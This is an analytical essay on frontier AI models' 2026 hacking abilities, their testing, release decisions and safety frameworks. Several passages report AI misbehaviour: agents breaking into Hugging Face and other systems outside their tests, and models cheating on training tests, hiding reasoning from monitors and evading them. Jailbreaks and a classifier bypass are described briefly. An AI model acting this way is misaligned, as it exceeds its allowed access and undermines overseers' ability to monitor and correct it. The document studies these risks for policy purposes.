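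AISLE's test was much easier than the original task because AISLE had already located the relevant code. Finding a flaw in a whole operating system involves deciding where to look and rejecting many false leads. A model that recognises every flaw it is shown can still be of little use for finding one if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 10,000 parts and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the harmless parts would raise about 500 false alarms. If it flagged only 0.1% of them, it would raise about 10.

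AISLE acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether models could find vulnerabilities unaided. It argued that the software around a model, which chooses what to examine and checks the answers, matters more than the model itself. AISLE sells such software, but it could still be right. If it is, attackers could also build good software around cheap models, and the danger would extend well beyond Mythos Preview. The test therefore gives little support to people who cite it as a reason to worry less about AI and zero-days.

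A similar dispute arose over exploits. Before the Mythos announcement, outside researchers had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw once the researchers knew about the flaw. Anthropic replied that Opus had needed human guidance and Mythos Preview had not. If both are right, the newer model may add little for experts who can guide a model but a great deal for people who can't.

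Later evidence mostly went against the view that the April results came from easy tests. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* described a flaw in server software that was still present in the latest version at the time of the test. The flaw would have let an attacker run commands on any vulnerable server they could reach over the network.

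Irregular's browser test had the same weakness as Anthropic's, because the testers had switched off the sandbox. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit for it, but Irregular acknowledged that the exploit would not fully compromise a normally configured browser. The sceptics' warning about browser results therefore still applied months later.

Software makers' records also suggest that AI was finding many real flaws. According to Martin, Richard Horne of the NCSC said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne partly credited AI, though he didn't say how many of the flaws a model had found or how many an attacker could have used.

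### A zero-day from criminals

The zero-day that Google announced on 11 May 2026 is the best-known sign that criminals, too, were using AI to find flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group had discovered several prominent criminals planning to use the zero-day together against many targets. Google worked with the maker of the affected software, thought it might have stopped the criminals in time, and reported no victims.

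The exploit bypassed only the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password. But stolen passwords are cheap and plentiful, and the second check exists to stop people who have them. The exploit could have been very valuable to a gang that already had thousands of stolen passwords.

Google's analysts inferred that the criminals had asked a model for help, but had no record of the requests. They relied on the kinds of signs Lindsay Kaye looks for, including teaching-style explanations, a neat textbook layout and an invented severity score. The invented score is probably the best clue.

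These clues suggest that a model wrote the exploit, but they don't show who found the flaw. A criminal could have found it and then had a chatbot write the code. Google's argument that AI also helped find the flaw rests partly on the type of flaw. A programmer had built an exception into the login system that contradicted the system's own security rule. Traditional testing tools tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models are good at noticing them, but people can also notice them by reading the code. Google expressed high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but the published evidence is considerably stronger for the writing.

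The exploit complicates both sides of the argument over Mythos Preview. Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, and the criminals presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. If so, some other model was good enough, as the sceptics had said. But this also means that criminals had gained the dangerous capability without Mythos Preview. SC Media noted that it was unclear when the criminals had made the exploit, so it may predate the Mythos announcement.

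Some reactions went too far. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SC Media that AI-powered attacks had "moved from theory to reality", but this exploit may never have been used. John Hultquist of Google said that for every zero-day his team could trace to AI there were "probably many more out there", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He may well be right, since a careful criminal would remove the explanations and the invented score, but we can't estimate how many others there are from one known case.

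Google's report also described state hackers using AI on flaws that were already public. A North Korean group called APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse such flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts thought managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. A person would have needed a great deal of time to turn the information, much of it public, into a tested collection.

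### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report describes a credential-theft campaign that criminals built and launched in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, AI agents managed the scanning and fixed errors without continuous instructions from a person. The agents ran from a victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from addresses that other organisations might trust. Google considered the attack's speed and independence more important than its techniques, which were familiar.

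Google also found a server on which an attacker had used agents to collect and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. A China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but Google saw no sign that the group had got beyond attempts to build it. Google had also not seen anyone use AI to carry out a whole attack on a real target without human help, from discovering a zero-day to exploiting it.

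Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", based partly on a system called exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, identified the system's users and reported that such tools gave up stealth for speed, leaving obvious traces even when they succeeded.

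In November, exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, as Markovic reported, so it didn't have to discover any. This was therefore different from what Google had said in September it had never seen. A company that had installed the fixes would have been safe from those exploits.

"Autonomous" also had a narrower meaning than the announcement suggested. Mancini (2026) reported in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5" on its scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. This is consistent with an exploit operation that needed no human help once it was running, since someone still has to set up the system and decide what it is for. The announcement also promoted Google's own AI defence service, which gave Google a reason to choose the more dramatic wording.

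Even so, speed can matter a great deal when the flaw is public. A clinic might install fixes 14 days after they come out. If an expert needs 10 days to turn a fix into an exploit, attackers have 4 days to use it against the clinic. If an agent needs 1 day, they have 13, more than three times as long. A company that installs every fix on the first day would be no worse off. These figures are made up, and they leave out the exploits an agent can produce for flaws that no expert would have bothered with. The noise that such tools make won't protect the clinic if nobody there is watching for intruders.

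Models have also broken into real systems without any criminal involved. Martin reported that, during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents make it harder to argue that agents can succeed only in simulations, but they also support the sceptics' point that a capable attacker often doesn't need a new exploit.

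### The UK's test of a hardened network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitated the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and this time nobody deliberately left a way through. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design.

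GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
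| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, but smaller than most companies' |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Security staff responding | None | None |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model that sometimes fails could do the same. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times out of 12 about once in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Treating the runs as independent, we can be fairly confident that it succeeds on this network at least three quarters of the time. That is a strong result for so few runs, but it applies only to this network.

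Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some articles compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that building a network is a different task from breaking into one. A useful comparison would be with human experts attacking the same network, but AISI didn't report one.

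AISI was more impressed by the models' methods. The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools when existing ones weren't enough, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. This is relevant to the "available elsewhere" objection because the models were doing original research rather than only repeating published techniques.

The test had several important limits:

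- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.
- Automated security controls were running, but no staff were there to notice the intruder and respond. The results therefore don't show whether the models could stay hidden or do lasting damage in a real company.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
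- The network had no cloud systems and no real users. That meant less for the models to find their way through, but also fewer weaknesses to exploit, such as employees who might open a malicious email.

The mistake weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside more than it weakens the claim that they could take over the network once inside. AISI plans to test the two separately. The lack of internet access probably hurt the models' results, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about what the models can do in a simulation, but a company with alert defenders could be harder to attack than Zero Energy.

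On the day of the results, the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. A week earlier, as Martin had reported, the agency said that the tools used in real AI-assisted attacks gave typical attackers no new capability. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described attackers the agency had observed, while AISI had tested two of the strongest models without their safeguards.

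### Whether other models can do the same

Once a model can find unknown flaws, people who think the risk is overstated can no longer argue that a search engine would turn up the same information. They tend to argue instead that other models can do the same thing. Whether that argument holds depends on the task and on how much help the model got.

| Task | What the evidence shows about other models |
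|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has picked out | Small open models can often do it. |
| Writing an exploit for a known flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes managed it, at least once with human guidance. Mythos Preview was far better. |
| Finding an unknown flaw in a program that a person has chosen | Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have done it. The criminals Google caught in May probably had help from some other model. |
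| Taking over a hardened network with no planted route | Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done it in AISI's tests. |

The reply is therefore strong for the first task but weak for the last. Even for the last task, nobody knows how unusual the two OpenAI models are, because AISI hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so a leading model from a few months earlier wasn't an adequate substitute.

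Open-weight models are quickly becoming substitutes for closed ones, however. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. Open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models on specific hacking tasks and in simulated networks. They were also much cheaper to run, and users could easily get around their safeguards.

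If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, that would happen between March and June 2027. These dates are rough guesses, since a gap measured on one set of tests may not hold for harder ones. But they suggest that the claim "other models can do it too" is usually false when a leading model comes out, though it becomes true within a year.

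The months before an equally good open model arrives matter more for zero-days than for ransomware code. If defenders find and fix a flaw in that time, attackers who later use the open model to find the same flaw can exploit it only on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

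## How risk claims shape release decisions

A developer whose model can find zero-days has several options besides releasing it to everyone and keeping it for its own staff. These options differ in how much they hinder attackers and how much they restrict everyone else.

### Options between full release and none

| Option | What attackers can still do | What defenders lose | What researchers lose |
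|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's parameters | Run it privately, remove its refusals and keep it for good | No access, but they face better-equipped attackers | Nothing |
| Staged release, weaker versions first | Use the weaker versions, or build their own copy | Early use of the strongest version | The chance to study the strongest version early |
| Public release with refusals and classifiers | Try to get past the safeguards, at the risk of losing their accounts | Some legitimate work, when the safeguards block it | The same, plus access to the parameters |
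| Vetted access | Steal or borrow an approved account, or use another model | Everything, for those who aren't approved | The chance to check the developer's claims without its permission |
| Internal use only | Break into the developer's systems, or use another model | Everything except the flaws the developer reports | Almost everything |

Developers often combine these options. Anthropic, for example, now sells one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, which lets them do work that Fable blocks.

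Classifiers mostly inconvenience people who aren't attackers. In Fable 5, the first public version, a weaker model answered whenever a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but attackers are presumably much rarer than that. If one session in 1,000 came from an attacker (an invented figure) and 50 triggered a classifier, at least 49 of those 50 would belong to other people. Those people would still get an answer from the weaker model, which is better than a refusal.

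Anthropic admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner. Five months later, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

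Refusals are getting harder to bypass, but an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers and staff can ban an account that keeps trying. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure.

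Limiting access to vetted users hinders unapproved defenders most when their work resembles an attack. The Blue tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security workers, loosens Astra's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits without Blue access and 92% with it. Defenders use such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so a hospital technician without approval loses help with that decision. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of requests for hacking help of any kind.

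Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts open models, while taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests. No customer had asked for the attack, so vetting customers wouldn't have prevented it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

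### Cyber thresholds in the safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks, and the table uses their 2025 versions.

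| Framework | Hacking ability that triggers stricter rules | Comparison with existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Implied, since the bottlenecks are today's |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding flaws and writing working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal | None |
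| Anthropic | No formal threshold in the 2025 versions, which listed hacking as an ability to keep investigating | None |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, since uplift is a comparison |
| Meta | Automatically taking over a well-protected company network, automatically finding and exploiting zero-days in popular software, or enabling fraud on a huge scale | Yes. The strictest level applies only if the model would uniquely make the outcome possible. |

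A model that writes basic ransomware doesn't reach any of these thresholds, however much it writes, unless the ransomware helps attackers do something on the list. The frameworks are therefore largely consistent with the sceptics' view that attackers don't lack common malicious code. Evidence that WormGPT was feeble has little bearing on the reasons developers now give for restricting a model.

The thresholds differ more in whether they compare a model with what is already available. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, so a model would reach it even if rival models could already do the same. Meta's threshold uses the word "uniquely", so a second model with the same ability might not count. Whether a model meets Google's threshold depends on the baseline, which could be the world before AI or the world with last month's models.

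OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This is partly reasonable, because safeguards on one model do less good when attackers can use another. But it also means that the least careful developer can lead others to lower their standards.

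Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and two months later it withheld Mythos Preview, saying the policy hadn't required it to. The best-known decision to restrict a model because of cyber risk was therefore a judgment by the company's leaders, which makes it harder for outsiders to predict what they would do next time.

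### GPT-2

People who think developers exaggerate often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce deceptive text, such as fake news and spam, not to write malware.

The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and gave outside researchers early access. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This was an early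 argument from marginal risk, although OpenAI had itself released the baseline model three months earlier.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could build a model like GPT-2 themselves. In August it had said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had published a full-size version by then.

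The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 has at least three possible explanations. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay in releasing it may have discouraged people, or somebody may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The first seems the most likely, because the model's text often wandered off the subject, but we can't tell from the staged release which explanation is correct.

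OpenAI worried about releasing GPT-2, which turned out to do little harm. The case also shows that withholding a model achieves little when several groups can copy it within six months. But the worry wasn't silly, since by 2026 OpenAI was reporting many cases of scams and covert propaganda that people had written with its later models. OpenAI foresaw how people would use such models but overestimated GPT-2's ability. The case is even weaker evidence that Anthropic overstated the risk of Mythos Preview, which had already found real flaws when Anthropic decided to restrict it.

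### gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a harder release decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It couldn't rely on the models to refuse harmful requests, because users can train refusals away. So its researchers did the harmful retraining themselves, trying to make the larger model as good as possible at biology and at hacking, for example by training it on puzzles like those in hacking competitions.

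The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it didn't substantially improve on what anyone could already download. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release.

The first comparison suggests that the model wasn't very dangerous, while the second suggests that it added little danger. Only the second is an argument from marginal risk. That argument would have supported releasing even a fairly dangerous model if an equally dangerous one was already available, so it needs to be paired with the first comparison.

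This test was better than most because it measured what a capable attacker could do with the model after removing the safeguards. Its main weakness is that it measured only what OpenAI's researchers could manage in the summer of 2025. OpenAI can't withdraw the model, and anyone who kept a copy can still attach it to better software or retrain it with better methods. A year later that seems a small worry for gpt-oss, because newer open models are much stronger, but the same reasoning would be riskier for a model close to the threshold.

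### Claude Mythos Preview and "fear-based marketing"

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. About 50 organisations had access at first. By June 2026, roughly 200 in more than 15 countries had access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

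Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that the model gives users more help than other sources, such as search engines. Marcus Hutchins asked for this comparison in 2023, and a model that finds unreported flaws offers help that those sources don't.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". That same spring, OpenAI let only vetted defenders use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests.

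OpenAI kept the ordinary GPT-5.4 public and restricted a version with looser safeguards, while Anthropic withheld its whole model. Altman could therefore have thought, without contradicting himself, that Anthropic was withholding too much. But OpenAI also treated some hacking help as too dangerous to give to strangers, so his remark is hard to read as a denial of the risk. By September OpenAI was limiting access to its leading model's hacking abilities.

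The remark may still have been partly right about marketing. Restricting Mythos Preview brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and the members of Glasswing were the kind of large customers AI companies want.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after the first announcement. That short gap is weak evidence that the danger was overstated, because the public didn't get the ability that Anthropic had withheld. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

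The decision therefore depended on how hard the safeguards were to evade. Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Within weeks, the US government learned of a way around the safeguards and barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access. The models were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

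Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic had called the technique narrow and fixed it quickly, which was possible because the model ran on its own servers. But a thousand hours of testing hadn't prevented the problem, and attackers may still find it worthwhile to target a safeguard that fails once in a few hundred attempts if success gives them a zero-day.

### How OpenAI handled its "Critical" rating

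On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

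Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra was Critical, and on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it released the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model rated "Critical" if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version, it hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to such a model, which the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized. OpenAI's leaders ended up deciding what was sufficient when a finished product was already waiting, after an internal group of advisers made a recommendation.

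In outside testing, four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that let users get help writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. It also accepted some disruption for legitimate users, warning that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

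The rating itself was probably not exaggerated. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it escaped the sandbox in a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it escaped the sandbox in the official release. This result answers the sceptics' best objection to Anthropic's and Irregular's browser tests, which was that they left out the sandbox. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

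A stricter reader could have rated Astra High rather than Critical. Irregular's researchers saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in their own tests, and a browser and an operating system are only two of the "many" systems the definition requires. OpenAI chose Critical, which obliged it to do more, though that label may also appeal to customers who want the strongest security tool available.

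### What the public can use in December 2026

| Model | Who can use it | Hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Classifiers guard against exploits and other attack work. |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved by Anthropic | The same model, with safeguards lifted for approved security work |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | Defensive work such as checking code for flaws. OpenAI blocks most exploit writing. |
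| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Also proof-of-concept exploits and much authorised attack testing |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in Daybreak Red, a stricter tier | Finding flaws and turning them into working exploits |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and also rated it Critical. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the company said the model wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same supporting software.

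It would be true to say either that OpenAI released its most dangerous hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, or that it withheld it. Arguments about whether a company "released" a model often miss that both can be true. Permissions now determine what the public can use, and a company can change them in an afternoon.

Both companies are giving more defenders access. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Open-source projects need this help more than most, because volunteers maintain many of them and can't easily handle many reported flaws at once.

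### Doubts among staff

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use.

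These doubts were mostly about the models' own behavior, not about criminals using them. The sources described models that cheat on their training tests, hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, and are difficult to contain. Hacking ability makes such a model more dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but vetting customers doesn't make the model obey. The story doesn't cover AI malware, so citing it as evidence about that risk is a mistake.

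The anonymous sources don't show how common these opinions are, since two dozen people could be a small minority of the staff. OpenAI's published tests support part of the account. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. In the same tests, Astra was less likely to break safety rules without being told to, so the results raise more concern about monitoring than about Astra's behaviour.

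An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The point about internal models is correct, and it weakens the case for restricting models to internal use as a permanent solution. That restriction would also leave a few companies with tools that nobody else could examine or defend against.

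### When a delay helps

Restricting access to a model that finds software flaws gives defenders a head start. The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in popular software. If the developer releases it to everyone, attackers and defenders can all start using it immediately. If the defenders together fix 150 flaws a month, the number of open flaws falls steadily to zero over about 6.7 months. One flaw that attackers can exploit for one month is one flaw-month, so the total exposure is ½ × 1,000 × (1,000 / 150), or about 3,333 flaw-months.

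Now suppose the developer gives the model only to selected partners, who fix 100 flaws a month, and attackers get an equally good model after six months. At that point 400 flaws remain. From then on everyone has such a model, so the exposure is ½ × 400 × (400 / 150), or about 533 flaw-months, which is 84% less.

| Reduction in exposure | Attackers catch up after 2 months | Attackers catch up after 6 months |
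|---|---|---|
| Partners fix 20 flaws a month | 8% | 23% |
| Partners fix 100 flaws a month | 36% | 84% |

The benefit of a restricted release depends on how many flaws the developer's partners fix before wider release, so a short delay with fast fixing achieves more than a long delay with slow fixing. If the partners fixed nothing, the restriction would only postpone the same exposure. A developer that announces a restricted release should therefore also report how many flaws its partners have fixed.

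When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. By the autumn, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, and Mozilla began issuing fixes soon after OpenAI reported 81 serious Firefox flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber. That is encouraging, but Mozilla has paid security staff, so its response may not be typical. Nobody has published what share of all the flaws found by these models has now been fixed.

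The relevant delay ends when attackers can get the same help without effective safeguards, which may be later than when a rival matches the model. OpenAI's release of Astra in September didn't by itself end the head start Anthropic had created in April, because OpenAI also blocked most exploit writing. An open-weight model of the same strength would end it. Open models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so the six-month column is the more realistic one, but a single careless developer could make the two-month column apply to everyone.

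The example is also too optimistic in treating a fixed flaw as harmless. Axios reported that Anthropic found a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Owners who install updates slowly could even be worse off for a while, as fixes come out faster than they can install them.

Giving more partners access speeds up fixes but makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its access within six months, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen parameters because the developer can close it, so a larger group is probably still worthwhile if the developer monitors how partners use the model.

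Delaying a model's release also does not stop attackers who already know of a flaw. A government that has kept a zero-day secret for years loses it when a partner with early access to the model finds and fixes the flaw. This is a reason to give defenders the model early rather than keep it purely internal.

For ordinary malware, almost nothing would be fixed during a delay. Withholding a whole model for six months because it can write ransomware would therefore mostly postpone the problem by six months, while everyone else lost substantial benefits.
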